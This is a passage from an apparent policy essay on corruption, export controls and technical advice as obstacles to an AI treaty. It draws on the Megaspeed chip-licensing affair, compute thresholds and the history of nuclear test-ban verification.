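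A promised job is harder to detect than a payment because the benefit arrives after the official has left office. Darleen Druyun, a senior procurement official in the US Air Force, discussed a job at Boeing while negotiating with the company over a multibillion-dollar lease of tanker aircraft. She pleaded guilty in 2004 and received a nine-month sentence. She admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, in part as a parting gift to her future employer.

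Blackmail leaves even less of a financial trail, since the official may gain nothing. In the 1950s, when sex between men was a crime in Britain, Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men and blackmailed him. He passed them naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. They also paid him, so one case can involve both blackmail and payment.

A foreign intelligence service may recruit an official through money, blackmail, friendship or shared beliefs. Ana Montes, the leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years out of political conviction and took almost no money, so a search of her bank accounts would have revealed very little. Recruiters may also want information more than a favourable decision. In the earlier example of a training limit, where the Senate would accept any text up to 33,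 a Chinese negotiator who learned that number could refuse anything lower.

### How to buy a committee cheaply

To bribe an official who decides alone, a briber must pay that official's full price. *Bribing Voters* (2007), by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, showed that bribing a committee can cost far less than the need to win a majority suggests.

Suppose a committee of nine is voting on a measure that needs five votes and would cost each member 10 if it passed. Buying five votes outright takes a little over 10 each, or 55 at a price of 11. Instead, the briber promises every member 11 for a yes vote that proves pivotal and 1 for any other yes vote. Each member then faces these choices:

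| Yes votes among the other eight | Member's result from voting yes | Member's result from voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer (the measure fails) | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 4 (the member decides) | 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| 5 or more (the measure passes) | 1 − 10 = −9 | −10 |

Each committee member is better off by 1 voting yes, whatever the others do, so all nine vote yes. No single vote is then pivotal, because the measure would have passed without it, and the briber pays each member only the smaller amount of 1, or 9 in total. Each member ends up 9 worse off than if the whole committee had refused. In principle, the smaller payment could be a cent.

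The promise of 11 matters even though the briber never pays it. If the briber offered only 1 for each yes vote, four members could take the money while the other five voted the measure down. None of those five would switch, because a fifth yes vote would pass the measure, and the member who cast it would lose 10 and gain 1.

The scheme requires the briber to see how each member voted, which a secret ballot would prevent. The briber must be able to afford to pay 55 if exactly five members vote yes, and members must believe the promise to pay even though no court would enforce it. Members must also be unable to make a binding agreement with one another to refuse.

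Five of the nine members must refuse bribes on principle to defeat the measure. If three refuse, the other six still pass it, and the total cost of the bribes falls to 6. If four refuse, the measure still passes, but each of the remaining five votes is pivotal and the total rises to 55.

The scheme becomes much less attractive to the briber if members care about their own recorded vote as well as the outcome. Suppose that damage to reputation, a guilty conscience or fear of prosecution makes voting yes as bad for a member as losing 6. The briber must now promise 7 to a member who is not pivotal and 17 to one who is. Nine votes then cost 63 under the scheme, about three-quarters of the 85 needed to buy five outright, up from about a sixth when members cared only about the outcome.

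Bribing a whole committee also creates more potential witnesses than bribing a single gatekeeper. If each person approached has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the offer, independently of the others, a briber who approaches all nine members of a committee has a 37 per cent chance of being reported.

The cost of bribery also depends on the voting rule. If the measure needed all nine votes, every yes vote would be pivotal and the briber would pay 99. But a consensus rule makes obstruction cheap, because someone who wants to stop an AI treaty has to bribe only one delegation. Under majority voting, the same person could use Dal Bó's scheme but would need it to work on half the delegations.

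Dal Bó's result is theoretical, and there seems to be no documented case of anyone buying a treaty vote in exactly this way. The logic applies equally to lawful inducements, such as a party leader promising good committee posts to everyone who votes with the leadership.

### Bribery at the United Nations

John Ashe, a diplomat from Antigua and Barbuda, was president of the UN General Assembly in 2013–14. In October 2015 federal prosecutors in New York accused him of taking more than $1.3 million from Chinese businessmen. They charged him with filing false tax returns and several people around him with bribery. Ashe died in an accident in June 2016, so no court ruled on the case against him.

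Courts did convict others. Ng Lap Seng, a property developer from Macau, wanted to build a UN conference centre there. According to the evidence at his trial, he paid Ashe and Francis Lorenzo, a diplomat from the Dominican Republic. The two helped produce an official UN document supporting the centre, and later changed it to name Ng's company. A jury convicted Ng in 2017, and he received a four-year sentence. Lorenzo pleaded guilty and testified against Ng. Sheri Yan, who ran a foundation in New York, pleaded guilty to bribing Ashe in a related scheme.

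In 2018 another New York jury convicted Patrick Ho, who represented a Chinese energy company, of bribing African officials. The payments included $500,000 to an account designated by Sam Kutesa, Uganda's foreign minister, who had succeeded Ashe as president of the General Assembly. Ho's lawyers called the payments charitable donations. Prosecutors did not charge Kutesa.

These cases show that businessmen tried to buy influence from holders of a senior UN post, but not that anyone bought a treaty. The president of the General Assembly chairs debates and can help people gain access to officials, but cannot adopt a text or vote on other countries' behalf. Ng wanted a building project and Ho wanted business for his company. A payment to change an arms control decision would probably be harder to discover. American prosecutors brought all of these cases, so discovery would probably be even less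 likely if the payment never passed through an American bank.

### Corruption and the Kyoto Protocol

Corruption does not necessarily work against treaties. In *Kyoto Protocol Cooperation* (2007), Per Fredriksson, Eric Neumayer and Gergely Ujhelyi studied when 170 countries ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. They found that more activity by environmental lobby groups made ratification more likely, especially in more corrupt countries.

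A simple model shows why. Suppose a government ratifies when

L + a × W > 0

Here L is what lobbies offer for ratification minus what they offer against it, W is the net benefit of ratification to the public, and a is the weight the government gives to the public. A more corrupt government has a lower a, so the side that offers more has greater influence on its decision. If ratification would benefit the public by 4 and lobbies offer 3 against it, a government with a = 1 ratifies and one with a = 0.5 refuses. If ratification would harm the public by 4 and lobbies offer 3 in favour, the government with a = 1 refuses and the one with a = 0.5 ratifies.

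Fredriksson and colleagues' finding concerns environmental groups, so the claim that corruption also amplifies industry lobbying rests more on the theory. Kyoto was also easy for many governments to join, because developing countries, which include most of the more corrupt states, faced no emission limits and could earn money from emission-reduction projects. The same governments might respond differently to an AI treaty that closed a profitable data centre. Because the study compares countries, it cannot show that any particular government sold its ratification.

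The result means that corrupt states will not necessarily stay out of an AI treaty. They may join readily if the treaty's backers offer them more than chip makers do, but a government that joined for that reason could leave if someone else offered more.

### Who decides where chips go

Many proposed AI treaties would control compute by controlling chips, so someone would have to decide who may receive the chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, already makes such decisions.

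An exporter applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee, a Commerce appointee, decides. A department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. A licence therefore depends on several gatekeepers. The officer who classifies the chip and the official who checks where it went also matter, because everyone above them relies on their reports. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

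BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. A committee from the same four departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on it. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A significant risk of future involvement in diversion is enough to list a company, even without proof of a crime.

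The known smuggling convictions mostly concern people who deceived export-control officials. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said that they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to disguise the goods and their destination, which meant they didn't need a corrupt licensing official. The department announced the pleas that December, on the same day that Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. If a company can get a rule changed in this way, it doesn't need to evade the rule or bribe the officials who apply it.

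By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The charges do not establish guilt, and none was against the company at the centre of that autumn's dispute over chip licensing.

### Were Megaspeed's chips diverted?

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, some of which served Chinese customers. Renting computing time to Chinese companies was legal in itself, but American investigators suspected that some of the chips had physically gone to China, which would have broken export controls.

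The Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) said it was meant partly to correct inaccurate reports. According to Legal 500's summary of the statement, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

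On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List. In the rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Financial Express reported that Singapore's inquiry concerned suspected false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly onwards. In mid-November, the outlet noted that no authority had publicly found a breach of export controls.

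Journalists have reported more serious suspicions. American officials who visited a Malaysian subsidiary's data centre in September 2024 found some chips still in their boxes but no conclusive evidence of diversion, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, which drew on the New York Times. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records suggested that Nvidia had undercounted its sales to Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said that it had inspected additional warehouses holding the missing hardware but would not say how many chips it found, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. The Information estimated that companies tied to Alice Huang had helped move at least $7.5 billion worth of chips to China, according to NDTV Profit.

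Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found "no evidence of any violations", according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex, one of the six linked companies, had lent money to the Megaspeed group. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

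The 50,000 chips missing from a count may still be in a warehouse, so their absence does not prove smuggling. It does suggest that the government should not have relied on Nvidia's count, because the company had a commercial interest in finding its customer honest. Tracking devices in the chips could have provided a check independent of the seller.

### The stalled inquiry

The reported contacts between Nvidia and the Commerce Department began in the summer of 2025, when Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In the following weeks, according to Business Today, BIS told its investigators to send any request involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, and not to mention Megaspeed in outside communications. People familiar with the matter said BIS imposed such restrictions for no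 other company.

In August Teter emailed the investigators to ask for a meeting and said Kessler had authorised him to contact them. They declined. They were worried partly because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the inquiry, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. Kessler told them to handle the case according to the regulations. A Commerce official said Kessler had not ordered anyone to meet Nvidia or share information, and Nvidia said its contacts with officials were meant to provide information and seek guidance.

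Late in 2025 the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to suspend its probe into Megaspeed and hand over the case. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says the sequence of events does not establish that Nvidia received favourable treatment or caused the transfer.

The transfer may have been meant to protect the inquiry, since officials feared that Commerce's dealings with Nvidia would compromise it. But the transfer also left Megaspeed's supplies unrestricted while prosecutors worked on a case they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Commerce could have restricted those supplies on evidence of risk alone.

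### "Commerce has the pen"

On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department listed the company ten days later.

The committee's rules make this delay puzzling. The Trade Representative has no seat on it. Bessent's side had a majority of three of the five votes if the Treasury took part, but only two of four if it did not. No public record shows whether the committee voted before November. Commerce chairs the committee and issues the rules, so Lutnick's officials could delay a listing even if they would have lost the vote. The other departments could have appealed to the president, so Commerce was not strictly a single point of failure,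 though it seems to have worked like one for some months.

Corruption is one possible explanation for the delay, but there are others. Commerce may have waited so as not to interfere with the criminal case. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025, and the administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Megaspeed's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence of special treatment. The reported restrictions on the investigators are stronger evidence, if accurate, because they applied only to Nvidia.

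The White House took at least one decision largely away from Commerce. On 16 November BIS announced new controls on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The rule will also give BIS, whose conduct had prompted the criticism, more licensing decisions to make, because it requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this requirement.

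### Allegations about private interests and espionage

Lutnick also faces questions about a possible conflict of interest. The New York Times reported that he had tried to weaken restrictions on AI chip sales, and that the changes would help a Malaysian data centre expected to serve a Chinese technology company. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report*, the data centre's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. This connection gives investigators a reason to ask who took part in the decision and whether he should have stood aside. It does not show that he acted for the client, particularly as he had argued publicly since 2025 that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The White House has said Trump has "complete confidence" in him.

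*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records broader accusations that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, made in December. She said that Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another million to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million for a White House ballroom. She added that Trump apparently owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares and that Lutnick's family evidently held some too. Warren called this a corruption scandal, but she presented the link between the gifts and the chip approvals as a question. If her figures are right, Trump has a conflict of interest that the criminal statute does not cover, but proving bribery would require evidence of an exchange.

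Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Some American officials suspected that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to gather information and influence his thinking on chip sales. He would have been a valuable target even without a government post, because Trump listened to him. In December 2025, when Trump cleared sales of more powerful chips to China, Lutnick said that the president and Jensen Huang had worked out the deal.

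The intelligence is disputed. A classified memo of 30 March 2026, overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, went to Lutnick and a few other senior officials. A person familiar with the memo told the Washington Post that it stated the CIA's findings more assertively than the agency had. NDTV Profit quotes a former official as saying some of Trump's security advisers "wanted to destroy the influence Jensen had over the president". Such a motive is a reason to want the underlying evidence, although it does not make the suspicion false.

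China denied that Alice Huang was a spy, and Singapore said it had not investigated her for espionage. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November with Trump's support. On 1 December he told House members that he did not believe Alice Huang was an intelligence asset or that he had shared confidential information with her, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*. By early December no court or government agency had publicly found that anyone in the affair had committed bribery or espionage.

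### What Congress is investigating

House Democrats opened an inquiry in November into whether Nvidia had influenced Commerce's handling of the Megaspeed case. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 15 November that his department had delayed restrictions despite repeated warnings. Republicans also criticised the department, with Senator Pete Ricketts saying after the listing that Commerce still had to explain why it "took so long".

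The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon had linked to China's military. These approvals may matter more than the Megaspeed case, because the exports were lawful and involved far more chips than the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's count.

Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee and then withdrew. The White House reversed the withdrawal on 1 December, about an hour after the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, threatened a subpoena. Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified on 3 December, and Scott told the company to preserve all its records on the matter. Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia but are treating it as a witness, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

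The Commerce Department holds the records most likely to show whether officials acted out of favouritism or caution, including Kessler's instructions to his staff, the Justice Department's request for a pause and any votes of the Entity List committee. A written request to delay the listing for the sake of the criminal case would support caution, while an instruction to spare Nvidia that came before any such request would suggest favouritism.

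Some members of Congress want a direct say in licensing. The AI Overwatch Act, proposed for the annual defence bill, would let Congress block certain exports of advanced chips. A company seeking a licence would then have to satisfy Congress as well as the executive branch. But Congress could only block exports that the executive had approved, so the act would not have forced Commerce to list Megaspeed sooner.

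## What officials understand about the technology

Officials can make bad decisions about an AI treaty because they misunderstand the technology, even when nobody has bribed or threatened them. Ministers, legislators and delegates have to judge how large the risk is, what a proposed limit would restrict, whether other states could cheat undetected, and which advisers to believe. Few of them have ever trained a model, and they don't need to have done so to make these judgments.

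### Four judgements

A person can get one of these judgements right and another wrong. A senator, for example, may understand the dangers of advanced AI well and still vote for a limit that does nothing to reduce them.

| Judgement | A possible mistake | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| How large the risk is | Dismissing a serious danger as science fiction | Wrongful refusal |
| What the limit would restrict | Assuming that a fixed cap will go on blocking the same abilities | Empty agreement |
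| Whether cheating could be detected | Thinking violations are easier to hide than they are | Wrongful refusal |
| Whether cheating could be detected | Expecting inspectors to find violations that they would miss | Misplaced trust in other parties |
| Whether an adviser is reliable | Treating an interested party's estimate as neutral | Any of the above |

Such mistakes can change whether a state meets the condition for joining given earlier, p > (A + C) / (B + C). With the invented values used there (A = 2, B = 10, C = 20), a state should join if the chance that its rival complies is above 73 per cent. Suppose the true chance is 85 per cent. An official who underrates the danger, and so values the treaty at 5 instead of 10, will demand 88 per cent and refuse. An official who values the treaty correctly but puts the chance of compliance at 60 per cent will also refuse. If officials are instead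 wrong about what the limit restricts, and the treaty doesn't cover the dangerous systems, the true B is close to zero and the state gains almost nothing even if everyone complies.

Most officials cannot check an adviser's technical reasoning, but they can ask what the adviser would have said if the facts were different. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that inspectors could detect a hidden training run. An independent adviser would say "they could not" 80 per cent of the time when that is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. If she says it, the official should put the chance that detection is impossible at 80 per cent. An adviser whose employer dislikes inspections might say it 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 90 per cent of the time when it is false. If he says it, the official should put the chance at only 51 per cent.

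### What a compute threshold restricts

Many proposals for limiting AI training use a compute threshold, a cap on the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

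The compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Regulators like it because a developer can work out the figure before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend it in *Training Compute Thresholds* as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support such rules.

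A fixed limit on training computation goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the amount needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued under a treaty with a cap of 10²⁵ operations, a model that needed the full amount at signing would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ two years later and 1.6 × 10²³, less than 2 per cent of the cap, after four years. The estimate is uncertain, and the four-year reduction would be about elevenfold if the halving time were 14 months and nearly 800-fold if it were five months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain appears only in very large training runs, so a low cap might stay effective longer than a high one.

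Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run, by letting it compute for longer before it answers or by training it on the output of a stronger model. A cap that applies only to the original run would not cover either method.

A negotiator who overlooked improvements in training efficiency might sign a treaty with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a ten-year term and a requirement that all parties approve any amendment. Four years later, several companies could be training the systems the treaty was meant to prevent, using less computation than the threshold and without putting any party in violation. This is why the draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares also restricts research into more efficient training.

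A treaty can let a technical body lower a threshold as methods improve, so it is a mistake to reject every threshold because the number will become outdated. Each reduction does, however, bring more universities and small firms under the rules. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) studied some 40 arms control negotiations and found that agreements lasted longer when they contained a wide range of measures for managing uncertainty over time. A negotiator who understands thresholds would therefore focus more on who may change the number, and how quickly, than on the opening number.

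### The 1958 Conference of Experts

The ban on nuclear tests is the fullest precedent for a treaty that depended on technical advice. President Dwight Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on how to monitor a ban. According to Barth in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but he gave way in May 1958.

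Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. The Soviet government saw the meeting as a formality before a treaty that was sure to follow, while the US government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, whereas the US State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

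Nuclear tests in the air and the sea were easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, because a deep explosion may be detectable only through seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts knew one way to tell the two apart: an explosion should push the ground upwards at every distant station, while an earthquake should pull it downwards at some. Western delegates pointed out that anyone could reverse a station's readings by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

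The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test named Rainier (a kiloton is the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT). The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference agreed on a plan based on his proposal and declared such a system technically feasible.

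The rivals had reached a real agreement, but no seismologist could say whether a five-kiloton limit on detection was good enough. That depended on what a country could gain from smaller tests and how much risk its government would accept. Richards and Zavales make the same complaint about an American panel that had studied monitoring earlier that year, which judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable even though it had no diplomats or political scientists.

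### Same explosions, different conclusions

Within months, new American tests had produced more data. American seismologists concluded that underground explosions caused weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so a monitoring system would have to pick each one out from a larger number of similar earthquakes. Soviet and American scientists met again in late 1959 and drew different conclusions from the same explosions:

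| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic magnitude of a test with a yield of Y kilotons | 3.65 + log Y | 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Larger earthquakes worldwide each year | 25,000 | 3,000 |

Part of the difference came from readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where signals are weak. The Soviet scientists left these readings out as unreliable, while the Americans insisted on using all the data. Both sides had scientific arguments, but including the readings made monitoring look harder. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American team included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. He found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its team to emphasise disagreement.

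Both formulas were wrong. According to later formulas that Richards and Zavales cite, a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 3.92 at the American test site in Nevada, almost exactly halfway between the two estimates. At what became the main Soviet test site, the same explosion has a magnitude of about 4.45, higher than either side had claimed.

In 1960, the United States proposed banning underground nuclear tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that threshold with conditions. American experts believed that it corresponded to about 20 kilotons, but it would have limited the United States to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and the Soviet Union to about 2.5 kilotons at its main site. Like a compute threshold for AI, the proposal limited something easy to measure instead of what governments cared about, which was explosive yield, and neither delegation knew how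 strict the limit was.

### The dispute over muffled tests

In 1958, Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a nuclear test ban, suggested that scientists at the RAND Corporation work out how a country might hide a test. They found that if a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would absorb much less of the shock. They calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton explosion.

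In 1959, two American physicists presented the Soviet delegation with the theory that a nuclear test in an underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. Albert Latter, who had helped develop it, opposed a test ban, and the Soviet chairman openly asked whether he had come to help end testing or to prevent that. Hans Bethe was a prominent supporter of a ban. His evidence should have carried more weight with a sceptical listener because it damaged his own cause. The Soviet scientists first claimed that a cavity would make no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. They later conceded that the theory was sound, but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

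The theory was correct in principle, but its supporters at first exaggerated the size of the effect. Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, notes that they later reduced the factor from 300 to 70. He considers the original claim a major reason the United States settled in 1963 for a treaty that banned tests in the air, underwater and in space but allowed them underground. Countries then carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next thirty years. Ringdal (1987) observes that the 1963 treaty did not significantly reduce the number of tests and mainly moved them below ground. The treaty stopped most of the radioactive fallout but barely slowed the development of weapons.

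American officials had also received alarming estimates of how many earthquakes analysts might mistake for nuclear tests. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number at about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

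Ignorance only partly explains the decision of 1963, since the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a ban before anyone proposed muffled tests. The dispute also helped improve monitoring. In 1959 the Panel on Seismic Improvement, a group of American scientists, reported that seismology had received less support than many other sciences, and the government then increased the field's funding more than thirtyfold. Still, officials treated a temporary gap in knowledge as a permanent limit on detection. Officials could do the same with AI if they rejected a treaty because nobody can yet check what a data centre is computing.

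### The seismologists' standing group

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a permanent group of scientific experts to study how countries could work together to detect seismic events. The group was still meeting in 1991 under a Swedish chairman, Ola Dahlman (progress report to the Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Its members designed ways to exchange data and tried them in three worldwide technical tests, the last of which began full operation in January 1995. Ringdal (1996) credits the group with much of the progress that made seismic monitoring the most developed of the test ban treaty's four monitoring methods.

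The group had a narrower job than the experts of 1958 and 1959. It had to make a network function, not decide whether a ban was acceptable or whose formula was right. Members could check whether the data arrived and whether analysts in different countries located the same events. When negotiations on a full test ban began in 1994, the mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, directed delegates to take the group's work into account. The resulting treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, close to the number of land posts that Penney had proposed almost forty years earlier.

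But the group worked for 18 years before serious negotiations started. Even with a design ready, the scientists couldn't make the governments want a treaty.

### The doubts of 1999

When the Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, the risk of muffled tests was again a main argument against it. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, told colleagues that a country could make a 70-kiloton test look like a one-kiloton test. The factor of 70 came from one American explosion of about 0.4 kilotons in a salt cavity, so Lott was applying it to a bomb nearly 200 times as powerful. A week before the vote, two professional societies of earth scientists said in a joint statement that only countries with long testing experience could credibly hide tests, and only up to a few kilotons. According to Sykes, a seismologist who supported the treaty, nobody challenged the senators' claims during the debate.

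Senators also had trouble finding a reliable adviser. Only the deputy director of the CIA testified specifically about verification, and that session was closed. In August 1997 the agency had warned that Russia had probably tested a weapon in the Arctic, and American diplomats had protested to Moscow, but the event was a small earthquake under the Kara Sea. Government analysts had first located it using only two seismic stations, while the international data centre placed it well offshore within hours. The CIA admitted in November that the event was not nuclear, but said experts could not tell whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Sykes suspects that the same team briefed senators in 1999.

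Some opponents understood the science. Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, argued that a complete ban on nuclear tests would put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", because it would obey the ban while other countries tested just below the level that monitors could detect. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, said that no one could verify a limit of zero. Both were right that very small tests might escape detection. Supporters replied that such tests would teach a country little of military value, a judgement that depends on knowledge of weapons rather than seismology.

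### The National Academies reports

After the vote, General John Shalikashvili, the president's adviser on the treaty, asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical objections. The panel's summary appears in the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The panel reported in 2002 that monitors could detect and identify explosions of one kiloton or more in any environment if the tester made no special effort to hide them. They could detect and identify explosions of 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. The panel also judged that the United States could keep its own warheads reliable without testing if it paid for the necessary work.

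According to Corden, the Obama administration asked for an update, which the National Research Council published as *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The report found that a country wanting no more than a 10 per cent chance of detection by international and open networks alone would have to keep its tests below one kiloton across most of the northern hemisphere's land, even in a perfect cavity. According to the report, Russia and China were the most capable of cheating. They could use small hidden tests to help modernise their arsenals, but would probably need several larger, detectable explosions before deploying strategic weapons of an entirely new type.

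The two reports answered many of the technical claims made in 1999. The National Research Council also said that technical findings could inform the judgement of whether the treaty served the national interest, but not settle it. Neither report led to another vote. George W. Bush's administration had no intention of seeking one, and Barack Obama never put the treaty to the Senate. Opponents could accept every seismic finding and still argue that a strong nuclear deterrent does more than a treaty to stop other countries getting nuclear weapons, a view summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008).

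### How expert communities change a state's position

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of how experts influence governments. An epistemic community is a network of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. When leaders face a problem they do not understand, they turn to these specialists for advice. Some of the specialists take government jobs and spread their view through the ministries. If members of the same community advise several governments, those governments may define the problem in the same way and so find it easier to agree.

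Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) applies the theory to nuclear weapons. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists developed the idea that enemies could make war less likely by limiting their weapons together. They also concluded that missile defences could be dangerous, because they encourage the other side to build more missiles or to strike first. Several of them joined the Kennedy administration, and others explained their ideas to Soviet scientists at private conferences. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

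However, politicians may choose experts who already agree with them. Adler accepts that governments pick among competing ideas for political reasons. Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) makes a related criticism of accounts of the ozone talks, arguing that the evidence remained uncertain and that the people who interpreted it for policymakers shaped which policies it seemed to require.

The history of the test ban supports both sides. Eisenhower had relied on Teller and other opponents of a ban until late 1957, when he set up a science committee whose members gave him very different advice. He created the committee in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, so he probably didn't choose its members for their views on testing. But he already leaned towards a ban, which may be why he listened to them. The scientists who met in 1959 had similar training but still divided by country, which suggests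 that a shared discipline alone doesn't create the shared standards of evidence that Haas describes. Even the 2002 panel is open to the objection about selection, because the man who requested it was responsible for winning support for the treaty. However, its members included three former directors of weapons laboratories.

### What officials know about AI

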